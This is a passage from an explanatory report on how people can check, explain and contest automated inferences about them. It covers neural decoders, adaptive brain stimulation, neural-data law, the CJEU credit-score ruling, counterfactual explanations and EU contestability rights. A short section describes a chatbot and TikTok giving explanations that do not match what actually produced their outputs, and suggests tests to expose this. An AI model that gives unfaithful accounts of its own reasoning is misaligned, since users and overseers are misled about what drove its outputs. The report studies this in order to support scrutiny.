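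*Beyond Accuracy* (Kim, Ballyk and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this result. The total loss from a planner's mistakes stays below a fixed limit, however long the planner runs, if every pair of goals produces distinguishable outputs. Otherwise, the loss keeps growing. In the paper's simulations, five artificial decoders with the same 50 per cent accuracy differed by a factor of seven in how far the planner strayed from the right target. The paper also reports a 9.6-fold difference in loss between two real decoders that had both scored 35.1 per cent in validation, but this is weaker evidence because the two scored 48.3 and 34.7 per cent on the data used to measure the loss. An overseer should still ask for accuracy on each pair of goals, starting with pairs where a mix-up would hurt someone.

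Software can also take over part of a conversation. Scientific American's *Do Brain-Decoding Devices Threaten People’s Privacy?* reports that a volunteer with a Neuralink implant uses the chatbot Grok to draft replies, which lets him speak at a normal conversational pace. Sankaran and colleagues distinguish such autocompletion, which can supply a thought the user has not had, from autocorrection, which starts from words she has tried to say. Confirming the sentence protects her less with autocompletion, because she may accept a reply that is merely good enough.

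### Acting before the user is aware of an intention

Nancy Smith, who was paralysed from the neck down, played a virtual piano through an implant in her posterior parietal cortex, a region involved in planning. She sometimes felt that the keys played themselves. In *Implicit mechanisms of intention*, Aflalo, Zhang and colleagues (2022) investigated why. Two participants chose when to make a movement and afterwards used a clock to report when they had first felt the urge. Activity in the region rose sharply hundreds of milliseconds before the reported urge.

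In a second experiment, one participant chose before each trial whether to take part. When she opted out, the planning activity either did not appear or quickly died away, so the early signal depended on a choice she had already made. The signal was still strong enough for a decoder to start a movement before she intended to start it. Aflalo and colleagues found that a suitable decoder could align the movement with her intention, but this gave up the time gained by decoding early.

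When brain activity begins relative to a person's reported intention may depend on where the electrodes are. *Neuronal responses in the human primary motor cortex* (Noel, Bockbrader and colleagues, 2025) reports on a paralysed man whose implant moved his hand by stimulating the muscles. On average, activity in his motor cortex began within about 120 milliseconds of the moment he reported intending to move. The study had only one participant, and his clock readings were imprecise.

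Noel and colleagues also found that the device's action changed his report. On some trials, they let the system detect his intention but prevented the hand from moving. He placed the intention about 200 milliseconds earlier on those trials than on trials where the hand moved. A user's memory of when she decided therefore depends partly on what the device did, which makes it less useful for determining whether the device acted too soon.

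Scientific American also reports unpublished work by the implant company Synchron. Its researchers found a signal that appears just before a user selects the wrong option on a screen and before she notices the mistake. The company could use this signal to pause and ask for confirmation, which would be slower than correcting the selection automatically but safer. With a pause, a false alarm would delay the user by a second instead of replacing a choice she meant to make.

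### Devices that stimulate in response

Deep brain stimulation sends electrical pulses into the brain, most often to treat Parkinson's disease. A conventional stimulator follows settings a clinician programmed. An adaptive one also records brain activity, estimates the patient's state from it and adjusts the stimulation automatically. In the notation used earlier, the recording is *x*, the estimated state is *z* and the stimulation is *a*. The patient sees none of these. She may notice that her tremor has returned, but cannot tell whether the device misread her state, the settings are wrong or the disease has progressed.

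Asking the patient to approve each adjustment would be impractical, since even one adjustment a minute would mean 960 requests in a 16-hour day. In *Researcher Perspectives on Ethical Considerations in Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation Trials*, 57 per cent of the researchers interviewed raised concerns about patients' autonomy and control. One thought the problem would be worse in psychiatric treatment, because patients may regard a tremor as a malfunction but their mood as part of who they are. A device that adjusts mood may also influence whether the patient later approves of the adjustment.

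Not all patients with stimulators want more control over them. *Changes in Patients' Desired Control of Their Deep Brain Stimulation* followed 52 people with Parkinson's disease from before surgery until six months after it. They came to feel more in control of their lives and wanted less control over the stimulator. In *The Lived Experiences of Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease*, some patients hardly used their remote controls, and one let his wife handle his. Another adjusted the stimulation meticulously to match his medication. These patients could take back control with the remote, so their willingness to leave the device alone does not show that they would accept one they could not override.

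According to the review *Using brain-computer interfaces*, Klein and colleagues interviewed 15 users of conventional stimulators about closed-loop devices. Some expected to express themselves better with a stimulator controlled by their own brain signals. Others feared that it would distort their sense of self, or that people would hold the device responsible for the user's actions.

The patient cannot approve each of the device's outputs, so she needs control over the rule that produces them. She and her clinician can agree in advance on the lowest and highest stimulation it may deliver. Being able to switch the device back to fixed settings lets her veto its adjustments, though she loses the benefit of adaptation while those settings are in use. If the device logged each state it estimated and each adjustment it made, the clinician could compare the log with a symptom diary. For mood, the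 diary should include observations from someone close to her, because the stimulation does not affect that person's judgement.

### Distinguishing one's own words from the decoder's

A user who intends to pick up a cup can see whether the arm picks it up. Speech is harder to check. Maslen and Rainey point out that people often begin a sentence with only a "hazy" intention, such as to disagree politely, and find the words as they speak. If the device then produces a polite disagreement, the user has no finished sentence in mind to compare it with, and may not know whether the software changed anything.

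They propose a different sense of ownership, in which a user owns a sentence if, on reflection and knowing that the device may have influenced it, she would endorse it as consistent with her values and beliefs, or could give other reasons for endorsing it. She can therefore own a phrase that the software mostly predicted, and can disown an intrusive thought even if the software decoded it perfectly. She might also bear some responsibility for using a device that she knows makes mistakes, but not deserve blame for the particular words it produced.

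The output can influence the endorsement, which weakens this test. Matt Angle, who runs the implant company Paradromics, asked in Scientific American whether users who hand over some control will find the action alien or "begin to feel that that was what they wanted in the first place". Farahany expects that a chatbot which mediates everything a person says would gradually shape how that person thinks. Endorsement is a sensible standard for attributing a sentence to someone, but it is poor evidence that the decoder read them correctly.

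Researchers measure accuracy by asking users to copy sentences, which gives better evidence because the intended words are fixed before the output appears. In ordinary conversation, the interface could mark words where the language model overrode the neural signal and show the alternative. The user in the earlier example would see "can" with "can't" beside it. She would need to check only the marked words, which would take much less time than confirming every word.

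Users' reports suggest that they find it harder to observe their intentions as they gain practice. One user, T15, began by imagining that he was moving a mouse with his hand. Over time he stopped thinking about the movement and relied on what he called "intuition". Relying on intuition makes the device easier to use, but it leaves him less able to say which mental act produced a wrong click.

T15 has other ways to object when the decoder is wrong. He can correct text with his eyes, spell out a word, or type with a head-operated mouse at about six words a minute. A ten-word sentence then takes about 100 seconds, which is too slow for conversation but worth the wait for consent to surgery. One participant in the inner-speech study could communicate only with his eyes. Someone who loses that ability too would have to rely on the decoder itself to report its mistakes.

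For such a user, clinicians and relatives should treat any important decoded statement as provisional. They can ask the same question in opposite forms on different occasions, such as whether she wants to stay at home and whether she wants to move. A decoder biased towards "yes" will produce contradictory answers. She can also specify in advance, while she has another way to communicate, how many consistent answers are needed before anyone acts.

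### Rights over neural data

Controlling each output does not give the user control over the recordings or what others later infer from them. Trial participants interviewed by Klein and colleagues said that a closed-loop stimulator would require more trust in researchers to keep their data secure, and that its risks were hard to understand. T15's privacy mode gives him some control over the recordings by letting him decide when the system saves data.

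A right to a copy of the recordings would give T15 little help in checking his speech decoder. The decoder takes in 512 numbers every 20 milliseconds, so an hour of data contains about 92 million numbers that he could not interpret. He would need the decoded text, the rejected candidates, the version of the decoder and a record of what the system did with the result. The general right of access in European law can cover some of this if the provider has kept it.

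Laws specific to neural data mostly protect the recording itself. Scientific American reported in November 2025 that Chile and four US states had protected direct recordings of nerve activity. Farahany and Marcello Ienca, an ethicist at the Technical University of Munich, consider such laws insufficient because companies can combine neural data with other digital data and sell what they infer, such as someone's mental health or politics.

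California's definition of neural data excludes anything inferred from non-neural information, so it does not cover a mood a company guesses from someone's typing. But a score derived from a headset could fall under the state's general privacy law, which covers inferences used for profiling. In 2023, Chile's Supreme Court ordered Emotiv, a maker of consumer headsets, to delete the brain data of Guido Girardi, a former senator. The case was about data collected by the headset and did not settle what happens to conclusions a company has already drawn and passed on.

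UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on neurotechnology in November 2025. It covers more than the state laws because it also addresses non-neural data that can reveal mental states. But it is guidance for governments, so users cannot use it to demand anything from a company. In the United States, three senators introduced a bill in September 2025 that would require the Federal Trade Commission to review how the law should protect neural data.

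The gap matters most for consumer headsets, which estimate states such as focus and anxiety from electrical activity at the scalp. Most privacy rules for medical devices do not apply to these products. A 2024 analysis of 30 consumer companies by the Neurorights Foundation, a non-profit, found that nearly all took complete control of users' data. A buyer can see her focus score, but she can no more prove her true focus than a worker can prove her mood. She also cannot see what else the company infers from the same signal.

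Even a law that covered every inference would protect users mainly after data leave the device. Farahany now worries more about processing on the device, where a system may complete a sentence or correct a choice without disclosing anything to anyone. She and her colleagues propose that developers owe users a fiduciary duty to act in their best interests, like the duty a doctor owes a patient. Under such a duty, a company could not justify an automatic completion merely by showing that the user had accepted it. The company would have to show that the design served the user, including when the user wanted to say something to which the language model assigned a low probability.

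## What an explanation lets the person check

The fiduciary duty is only a proposal, but European law already gives people a right to an explanation of some automated decisions. In the notation *x* → *z* → *a*, an explanation describes one or both of the arrows. It is faithful if it describes the process that produced the result. The person usually sees only the explanation and the result, so she may notice that they conflict but be unable to find out why.

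### A refused phone contract

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union describes how a mobile phone operator refused an Austrian woman, called CK by the courts, a contract costing 10 euros a month. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which had found her not creditworthy enough.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment. The company went to court, arguing that a trade secret protected anything it had not already told her. It had given her a score and said that certain socio-demographic data had received "equal weighting". In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled that this was not enough for her to understand how the company had arrived at the score. The ruling became final, but the company told her nothing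 more. The City Council of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the company had already complied.

CK then went to the Vienna Administrative Court, which noticed that the information she had received showed very good credit standing, although the actual profiling had treated her as unable to pay 10 euros a month.

CK was shown a good score and then refused, so she could see that something was wrong, but she could not tell what. The company might have sent the operator a different score from the one it showed her, weighted her data unequally, or used data that were out of date. Or the operator might have required an unusually high score.

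The Vienna court appointed an expert, who listed the minimum that the company should disclose:

- the personal data behind each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula that produced the score
- the value that the formula assigned to her for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value, as when everyone aged 25 to 34 gets the same number of points

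With this information, CK could recalculate her score. But her result would also match if the company gave her a formula it had not used, with values chosen to produce her score. The expert therefore also wanted a list of scores that the company had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. Many formulas can produce a single score, but one that reproduces hundreds of scores is very probably the one the company used. Such a check could require other people's personal data, so the Vienna court asked the Court of Justice how to proceed.

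### What the Court decided

The Court held in February 2025 that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. The company must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. A description of equal weighting would therefore not be enough if the operator's assessment came from a different calculation. If Dun & Bradstreet had never given CK the profile it made for the operator, she could obtain it through her right of access. The company also had to explain why that profile differed from the result it had shown her.

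The explanation must be concise and intelligible. A company cannot meet this requirement merely by sending a complex formula or describing every step in detail, and it cannot refuse to explain because the system is complicated. The Court suggested that the Vienna court could accept an explanation of how much different personal data would have changed the result.

The Vienna court had also asked whether the company must give the person enough information to check that the explanation is accurate. The Court answered that she can check her personal data through the ordinary right of access, but it did not adopt the expert's list or require the company to give her the means to test the explanation. European law therefore requires a faithful explanation, but its recipient may be unable to tell whether it is faithful. The expert's list would let people check this, although most would need help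 to use it.

A company that objects to disclosure because of trade secrets or other people's data must submit the disputed information to an authority or court, which may be able to carry out the test instead. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, but the Court ruled that the GDPR does not allow this blanket exclusion.

An inspector with the formula and the records could recalculate CK's score and compare it with what the company told her. Authority staff are bound by professional secrecy, so giving them the formula would be less risky for the company than giving it to CK. But the judgment requires disclosure so that the inspector can decide what CK may see, and it does not order a check of the calculation. CK would be wise to request one explicitly. The Austrian court must decide the dispute itself, according to the Court of Justice of the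 European Union's press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025).

### Two explanations of the same score

*Two Means to an End Goal* (Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes explanations of an individual decision from explanations of a whole system, which also cover matters such as why an organisation uses it. CK needed an explanation of the decision about her. Two common kinds of explanation for an individual decision are feature importance, which shows how much each piece of data contributed to the result, and counterfactuals, which describe a change in the data that would have led to a different result.

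Suppose a phone company calculates

score = 30 + 4 × (years at current address) + (monthly income in hundreds of euros) − 15 × (missed payments)

and accepts applicants who score at least 60. Alice has lived at her address for two years, earns 2,000 euros a month and has missed one payment. Her score is 30 + 8 + 20 − 15 = 43, so the company refuses her.

To calculate feature importance, the company compares Alice with a reference applicant, whose score here is 30 + 20 + 25 = 75.

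| Factor | Alice | Reference applicant | Effect on Alice's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years at address | 2 | 5 | −12 |
| Monthly income | €2,000 | €2,500 | −5 |
| Missed payments | 1 | 0 | −15 |
| Total | | | −32 |

To give a counterfactual explanation, the company looks for a change that would add the 17 points she needs. It could tell her that she would have been accepted with an income of 3,700 euros.

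The two explanations give her different information. The missed payment lowered her score the most, but without it she would have scored 58 and still been refused. An explanation based on feature importance therefore may not show her what would have changed the decision. The counterfactual about income does show this, but it does not show that the missed payment counted at all.

Neither kind answers all four of an overseer's questions.

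| Question | Feature importance | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| Does a reading exist? | Yes, because the company must have calculated a score | Partly, because the result depends on her data, but there may be no mention of a score |
| What does it say? | Only if the company includes the score | No |
| Is it right? | No, though a strange factor may raise doubts | No, though it may reveal an error in her data |
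| What is it used for? | No | Partly, because it connects her data to this decision but not to other uses |

The third question is the hardest. Alice may be able to pay 10 euros a month even with a score of 43, and a faithful explanation of a bad formula doesn't improve the formula. The 14 experts Schmude and colleagues interviewed said more broadly that explanations and ways to challenge decisions are ineffective if the policy behind a system conflicts with the values of trustworthy AI.

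### How explanations mislead

An explanation can be true but incomplete. Suppose an advertiser targets women in Leeds whom a platform has classified as interested in debt advice. If the platform tells Alice, who was shown the ad, only that the advertiser wanted to reach women in Leeds, she will not learn what the platform inferred about her finances.

Even a full list of the advertiser's criteria may not explain why Alice saw the advertisement. *From Scroll to Sale* (2026) cites studies in which the people who saw an advertisement differed significantly from the audience the advertiser had intended, because the platform optimises delivery. The platform may have chosen Alice from thousands of women in Leeds because it predicted that she would click. The paper also cites research in which social media users found current transparency tools unhelpful for understanding the advertisements they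 receive. *Reckless Designs and Broken Promises* (2026) refers to a 2018 case study by Andreou and colleagues of Facebook's advertisement explanations, but the platform and its tools have changed since then.

A company can also choose among several true explanations. Alice would have been accepted with an income of 3,700 euros, with seven years at her address, or with an income of 2,200 euros and no missed payment. The company could give whichever explanation it found least embarrassing.

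Feature importance also depends on choices the company makes. If it compared Alice with someone who had also lived at the same address for two years, her address would not contribute to the difference in their scores. The choice of method also matters when factors interact. Suppose a score falls by 20 points only if an applicant has both missed a payment and moved recently. Removing either factor would restore all 20 points, so one method attributes 20 points to each, while another divides the 20 points between them.

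The most serious problem is an explanation that does not describe the real process. Testers can look for such explanations in the feed of an artificial account because they know everything the account has done. *From Scroll to Sale* describes a 2024 study in which Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou found that many of TikTok's explanations for recommended videos were incompatible with the behaviour of the automated accounts that received them. For example, if TikTok attributed a recommendation to an account's comments and the account had never commented, the explanation would be wrong.

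TikTok may have changed its explanations since then. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) reports that findings from audits of TikTok are often hard to reproduce and soon go out of date. The test also detects only some unfaithful explanations. If TikTok shows a cooking video to everyone because it is popular, "you watched similar videos" may be true of an account without being the reason it was shown the video.

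A stronger test is to change the supposed cause and check whether the result changes. The readable profiles that Mamie and van den Bergh studied would have done badly on this test, because changing the favourite genre to crime hardly changed the ranking. So "We recommended this film because your profile lists crime" would have been a poor explanation of the ranking, even if the profile did list crime.

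Alice can try something similar with a chatbot. Suppose she asks why its draft was so apologetic, and it replies that it was matching the formal tone of her request. Such a reply may not describe what shaped the draft. To test it, she can generate several drafts from each of three versions:

1. her original request, with memory on
2. the same request in an informal tone, with memory on
3. her original request, with memory off

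If the drafts become less apologetic only when memory is off, the chatbot's explanation was probably wrong or incomplete. She can run this test because she controls the request and the memory setting, but she can test a credit score this way only if the company lets her submit altered data.

### Using counterfactuals to challenge a past decision

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, ask whether a counterfactual gives someone enough information to demand that a decision be revoked. They set a fairly low standard. The information must show a serious possibility of error to justify a review, but it need not prove the decision wrong.

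They distinguish such a challenge from recourse, which means getting a better decision next time. For recourse, Alice needs to know about something she can change, such as her income. To challenge the decision, she needs to know whether the company relied on something that should not have counted, often something she cannot change, such as her age or race. So one counterfactual will rarely serve both purposes. A company may also be glad to tell applicants how to qualify, but it has less reason to help them find its mistakes.

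Huang and Grote consider three grounds for a challenge.

An explanation can help a person check whether a decision was discriminatory. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, scored badly on personality tests when he applied for low-skill service jobs, and the employers rejected him. He could blame the tests only if better results would have gotten him an interview. To show discrimination, he also had to show that his illness had lowered his results and that it was not relevant to the work. He had reports from earlier jobs showing that it had not affected his performance, but another applicant with the same test results might not have such reports.

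A person can also argue that a generally accurate model is wrong about them. In an invented example, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun, a vegan, is at high risk of chronic fatigue, and he learns that the prediction would be different if he ate meat. The model has probably picked up a real pattern, since vegan diets often contain less iron. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave him with too much iron, so the pattern does not apply to him. He can use this counterfactual only because he knows enough about iron and his illness to see the mistake.

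Counterfactuals are an inefficient way to find errors in the data. Suppose Alice earns 3,800 euros, but the phone company has recorded 2,000. She will notice the error at once if the company tells her that she would have been accepted with an income of 3,700 euros, but not if it tells her that she needed seven years at her address. Huang and Grote recommend asking people to confirm their records are correct instead.

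They also argue that people should be able to rely on any true counterfactual, even if it does not describe the smallest change. Suppose an employer would have hired Kenji if he had one more year of experience, but would also have hired him if he were white. He can challenge the decision on the second ground even if the employer tells him only about the first.

Ruling out discrimination takes many tests, because someone has to test combinations of characteristics as well as each one separately. For example, an employer might reject someone who would have been accepted as a white man, but not as a white woman or as a man of another race. Counting each characteristic on its own, *n* yes-or-no characteristics give 2ⁿ − 1 combinations, which is 7 for three characteristics and 1,023 for ten.

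Huang and Grote propose letting people ask their own questions, such as "Would I have been accepted with a different test result?" They would get a limited number of queries and could have help from a case worker who knows the law, the field and the model. People could then use what they know about themselves, and the company would have less control over which explanations they see.

Queries are limited because each answer also reveals something about the model. If the phone company told Alice the new score each time, she could work out its entire formula from her own score and three queries, each changing one factor. Answering only "accepted" or "refused" would reveal less, but it would also help her less. An inspector bound by secrecy could run many more queries without this risk.

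### How well the argument holds up

CK's case supports the view that one counterfactual is not enough, but it also shows that a person may need something simpler first to challenge a decision. CK had grounds for a review without any counterfactual, because the company's information contradicted the refusal. A counterfactual based on that information would not have helped her, because it already showed her credit standing as very good. She first needed to see the assessment that the operator had actually received.

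A counterfactual is reliable if the company obtains it by running the same system on altered data. If the company has since replaced the system, CK may learn little about the old decision from the new system's output. The company therefore has to keep the version it used. Otherwise, CK could get an accurate explanation of a system the company didn't use to assess her.

Discrimination is also harder to detect than the example of Kenji suggests. If a hiring system never receives an applicant's race, changing it cannot change the result, and the employer can truthfully say so. But the system may still use a postcode that closely correlates with race. Huang and Grote acknowledge this problem without trying to solve it. Kenji could ask what would have happened with a different postcode, but he would then need data about other people to show how postcode and race are related.

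Counterfactuals are even less useful when nobody can check whether the inference is true. Suppose a worker learns that software would not have labelled her "frustrated" if she had smiled. She knows which expression produced the label, but has no new evidence of how she felt. The counterfactual does help if she has a condition that makes it hard to smile, because she can argue, as Yaojun did, that the pattern does not apply to her.

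An overseer should first ask a company for the result it actually used and the data it had recorded. The affected person can use these to find many errors without knowing any statistics. Counterfactuals are most useful afterwards, for testing a specific suspicion.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The right that CK relied on covers decisions based solely on automated processing. If an employee of the phone company had considered her score before deciding, the right might not have applied. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act is meant to cover many such cases. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* page, a person can demand an explanation from the deployer, the organisation using the system.

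| | GDPR | Article 86 of the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| How the decision was made | Solely by automated processing | On the basis of output from a listed high-risk system, even if a person made the final decision |
| Effect on the person | Legal or similarly significant | Legal or similarly significant, and in the person's view harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights |
| What the organisation must explain | The procedure and principles actually applied | The role of the AI system and the main elements of the decision |

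Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so the GDPR takes priority for fully automated decisions. BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation, argues that the Court's reasoning in CK's case should also determine what counts as a "meaningful" explanation under Article 86. That would be sensible because both rights are meant to help people decide whether to challenge a decision. But Article 86 does not expressly require the deployer to disclose the inference itself. An applicant might learn that a credit score played a large part in a refusal without learning what the score was.

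Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk systems. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, they include systems used in employment, education, law enforcement, migration, the justice system and access to essential services. Article 86 excludes systems for critical infrastructure. Some listed systems can avoid the high-risk category if they have little influence on decisions, but AKOS, a Slovenian regulator, explains that systems that profile individuals never qualify for this exemption.

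Many systems that draw inferences about people still fall outside Article 86. Annex III does not list ordinary recommender systems or general-purpose chatbots as such, so Alice could not use Article 86 to ask why her feed was full of career videos. Emotion recognition is on the list, but Article 86 also requires a decision with a significant effect, so a caller whom software labels as angry and sends to a different agent would probably not qualify.

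When people can begin to use the right is less clear. The AI Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026. The postponement to December 2027 covers only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, according to the July 2026 amendment (Council of the European Union, 2026). The amendment did not change Article 86, which is in Chapter IX, so on a literal reading the article has applied since August 2026.

But the rules that classify systems as high-risk are in the postponed sections. A deployer could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk until December 2027, so Article 86 does not yet cover anything. Someone seeking an explanation could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, and that legislators would have postponed the article if they had wanted to. The second argument fits the wording of the amendment better, but the Court of Justice would have to settle it. The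 duty to tell people that a high-risk system is involved in decisions about them is also postponed, so some people may have a right to an explanation without knowing to ask for one.

BEUC wants official guidelines that encourage deployers to provide explanations without being asked. If a deployer thinks it owes no explanation, it should have to give reasons within a short, fixed time. Unprompted explanations would help people who do not know that an AI system was involved, and the reasons for a refusal would give people something specific to dispute.

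The transitional rules for older systems could limit Article 86 for much longer. Under the amended Article 111, the Act generally applies to high-risk systems that were on the market before the new date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design doesn't change. A private lender that keeps using an older credit model without significant design changes might therefore never have to explain its decisions under Article 86. If those decisions are fully automated, applicants can still demand an explanation under the GDPR.

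## Contesting and correcting an inference

An explanation may convince Alice that a company has made a mistake, but it does not change the result. For that she needs contestability, the ability to challenge a result and have it changed. What she has to prove and what she should ask for depend on what went wrong.

### Four grounds for a challenge

| What is wrong | Example | Evidence | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
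| The input | Alice asked about a friend's diabetes, and the chatbot recorded it as hers | The original conversation | Correct the record and redo every inference that relied on it |
| The inference | The system recorded her activity correctly but concluded that she is under 18 | A fact the system lacked, such as her date of birth | Replace the conclusion |
| Drawing the inference at all | The system correctly infers that she is pregnant | Proof that it drew the inference, and a legal or ethical reason why it should not have | Delete the inference and stop drawing it |
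| The use | The provider estimates her age to protect minors, then uses the estimate to set prices | Proof of the second use | Stop that use, even if the inference remains |

Alice can use facts about herself to settle a dispute over whether an input or an inference is correct. Those facts don't help if she objects to the system drawing a correct inference, or to the provider using it for the wrong purpose. If the only question on a form is "Is this correct?", a pregnant user must either confirm the inference that she is pregnant or lie. Participants in the study by Monteiro and colleagues would have had the same difficulty with the 23 accurate inferences that they did not think it worthwhile for the system to have.

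Contesting an inference on the wrong ground can make matters worse. If Alice proves to an advertiser that she is not pregnant, she makes its profile of her more accurate. If she objects to the advertiser guessing at all, she should ask it to delete the inference and stop making it, without saying whether it was right.

Misuse is usually the hardest to prove, because it happens inside the provider or at another company. An access request can help, since it covers why the data is processed and who receives it. The GDPR also requires organisations to collect data for specified purposes and forbids later processing that is incompatible with them. If an organisation says it estimates age only for safety, users can cite that statement when they challenge other uses of the estimate.

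### Challenging a result without understanding it

Walmsley (2020) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Value of Transparency* that people can contest a result without knowing how a system reached it. Machine learning systems are often difficult to explain, partly because their usefulness comes from finding patterns that their developers did not know about. But a person can still say that a result is false or unfair. One of his examples is COMPAS, software that some US courts use to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. Its developer treats the calculation as a trade secret, and some courts have not let defendants cross-examine the system as they could a human witness. Walmsley considers the lack of opportunity to challenge the score just as serious as the secrecy.

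He tentatively proposes three ways to make such systems contestable:

- A person reviews the output and treats it as one piece of evidence among others.
- Developers ask users during development whether the results seem accurate and fair.
- The system treats a challenge as a sign of error and learns from it, much as a music service learns from a "dislike".

Walmsley acknowledges that reviewers may be slow or have biases of their own. He adds that defendants have an interest in calling any high score wrong, so a system should not learn directly from their complaints. It could instead learn from how often parole boards override its advice, or from whether borrowers it rated as risky repaid their loans.

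Parking enforcement in Amsterdam shows how people can contest and correct an automated inference. Alfrink (2024), in *Contestable Artificial Intelligence*, describes camera cars that read number plates and check whether drivers have paid or have a permit. If a driver has not paid within five minutes, an inspector looks at four photographs and decides whether exceptional circumstances apply. The city added this review only after it had started using the cars and realised that some drivers, such as those who were unloading, deserved an exemption. It also built a website where drivers can see the photographs behind a fine and object.

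A driver can tell that the software misread her plate without knowing anything about computer vision, which supports Walmsley's argument. But she can tell only because the city shows her the photographs. If she had a right to object but couldn't see them, she would have little evidence beyond her own word.

### Evidence that justifies a reversal

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, ask what evidence should make an organisation reverse a decision by its own standards. They use loans as their main example, but the framework also fits age prediction. Let *y* be 1 if a user is an adult and 0 if not. Let *p*(*x*) be the true probability that someone with data *x* is an adult, and let τ be the probability above which the provider treats a user as one. There are then three decisions to compare:

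correct decision: *y*

best decision from the data: 1 if *p*(*x*) > τ, otherwise 0

actual decision: 1 if *p̂*(*x̃*) > τ, otherwise 0

*p̂* is the provider's model, which only estimates *p*, and *x̃* is the provider's recorded data, which may differ from the true data *x*. An error can come from the recorded data or from the model. Even with perfect data and a perfect model, the decision can be wrong about an individual, because *p*(*x*) is only a probability. Freiesleben and colleagues match a kind of evidence to each source of error.

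Incorrect data are the simplest case. The person proves the true value and shows that it would change the decision. In the phone-contract example, correcting Alice's recorded income from 2,000 to 3,800 euros raises her score from 43 to 61, which is above the threshold of 60. To make this argument, she needs to see the recorded data and submit altered data to the model, which Freiesleben and colleagues call "what-if" access.

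Evidence about the model comes from training it again. Developers make many arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers from which training starts, and different choices can produce models that are equally accurate overall but disagree about Alice. Suppose 100 such models assess her, and 70 classify her as a minor and 30 as an adult. If the best decision from her data is "adult", 70 per cent of the models are wrong, and if it is "minor", 30 per cent are. So whatever the right answer is,

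probability that a randomly chosen model is wrong ≥ min(0.70, 0.30) = 0.30

This result assumes that her recorded data are correct and that the provider had no good reason to prefer the model it used. If all 100 models agree, the bound is zero, but the inference could still be wrong because they may all have learned the same mistake.

The remaining kind is overruling evidence, meaning relevant facts that the system never considered. If software flags a student for cheating, the student might produce handwritten notes and earlier drafts. The flag may have been reasonable given the exam answers alone, but a professor should consider all the available evidence. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that an ideal predictor never makes more errors on average when it receives additional evidence. In practice, no model can process everything a person might submit, so the person has to persuade a human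 reviewer that the evidence matters.

They find that common explanations provide weaker grounds for contesting a decision. Suppose a counterfactual shows that a lender would have accepted an applicant almost identical to Alice. If the two ought to receive the same decision, one of the decisions must be wrong, but it could be the other applicant's. The two may also differ in a way that justifies different decisions. A lender can reasonably accept an 18-year-old and refuse an otherwise identical 17-year-old, who cannot legally take out the loan. Such an explanation shows at most that the model makes an error somewhere near Alice's data, as most models do.

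This is compatible with Huang and Grote's argument that a counterfactual can justify a review, because a review requires less evidence than a reversal. An organisation should review a decision when an explanation reveals something strange, but it needs evidence about the particular person to decide whether to reverse it.

Walmsley agrees with Freiesleben and colleagues that Alice doesn't need to understand the model. Her payslip is good evidence of her income however the score works. They differ over what else she needs. The human reviewer Walmsley proposes would give her someone to persuade but no new evidence, and his other two proposals mainly inform the developer. Freiesleben and colleagues would give her the recorded data, answers to her what-if queries and the share of comparable models that disagree. They argue that without such information the right to contest is effectively meaningless.

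That is convincing for a credit score, since an applicant rarely knows what the lender has recorded, but less so for age, because an adult already has a document that proves it. Their framework also deliberately leaves out ethical objections, so it does not cover complaints that a correct inference should not have been drawn or used. Walmsley's reviewer could hear those complaints if the organisation gave the reviewer authority to act on them.

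Supporting a challenge would be expensive because an organisation would have to train and check many models. What-if queries could also expose trade secrets. Freiesleben and colleagues reply that if an organisation cannot support a challenge, it is questionable whether it should automate the decision at all.

### Contesting a decision under Article 22

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation may make such a decision only if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. When the organisation relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. In *SCHUFA* (2023) the European Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision under Article 22 if a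 lender draws strongly on it.

Article 22 provides a right to contest but hardly any procedure. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (Hirsbrunner, Kleemann and Tahraoui, 2025) uses the legal scholars Kaminski and Urban's distinction between a contestation *rule*, which sets out details such as notices and deadlines in advance, and a contestation *standard*, which states only that the right exists. Article 22 is mostly a standard. The Regulation's general one-month deadline for answering requests applies, but Article 22 does not specify what the reviewer must examine or what would justify a reversal. Hirsbrunner and colleagues argue that the burden should be on the organisation to prove that its decision was fair and lawful, not on the person contesting it.

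Freiesleben and colleagues think that Article 22 already supports much of what they propose. Its right to express a point of view fits their recommendation that people should be able to submit additional evidence. They also argue that people should learn how far comparable models disagree, citing recital 71, under which organisations should minimise the risk of errors. This second argument is weaker, because recitals are not binding and recital 71 does not mention other models.

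### Rectifying data under Article 16

Article 16 gives people the right to have inaccurate personal data corrected without undue delay and incomplete data completed, including by adding a statement of their own. This right applies whether or not there was an automated decision. It works well for an income or an address, but two judgments of the Court show why it is difficult to correct an assessment.

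In *YS* (2014), applicants for Dutch residence permits wanted to see the documents in which officials had analysed their cases. The Court held that the legal analysis was not personal data, partly because an applicant could not check it for accuracy and have it corrected, as she could with a fact about herself. She had to challenge the analysis by challenging the decision on her permit.

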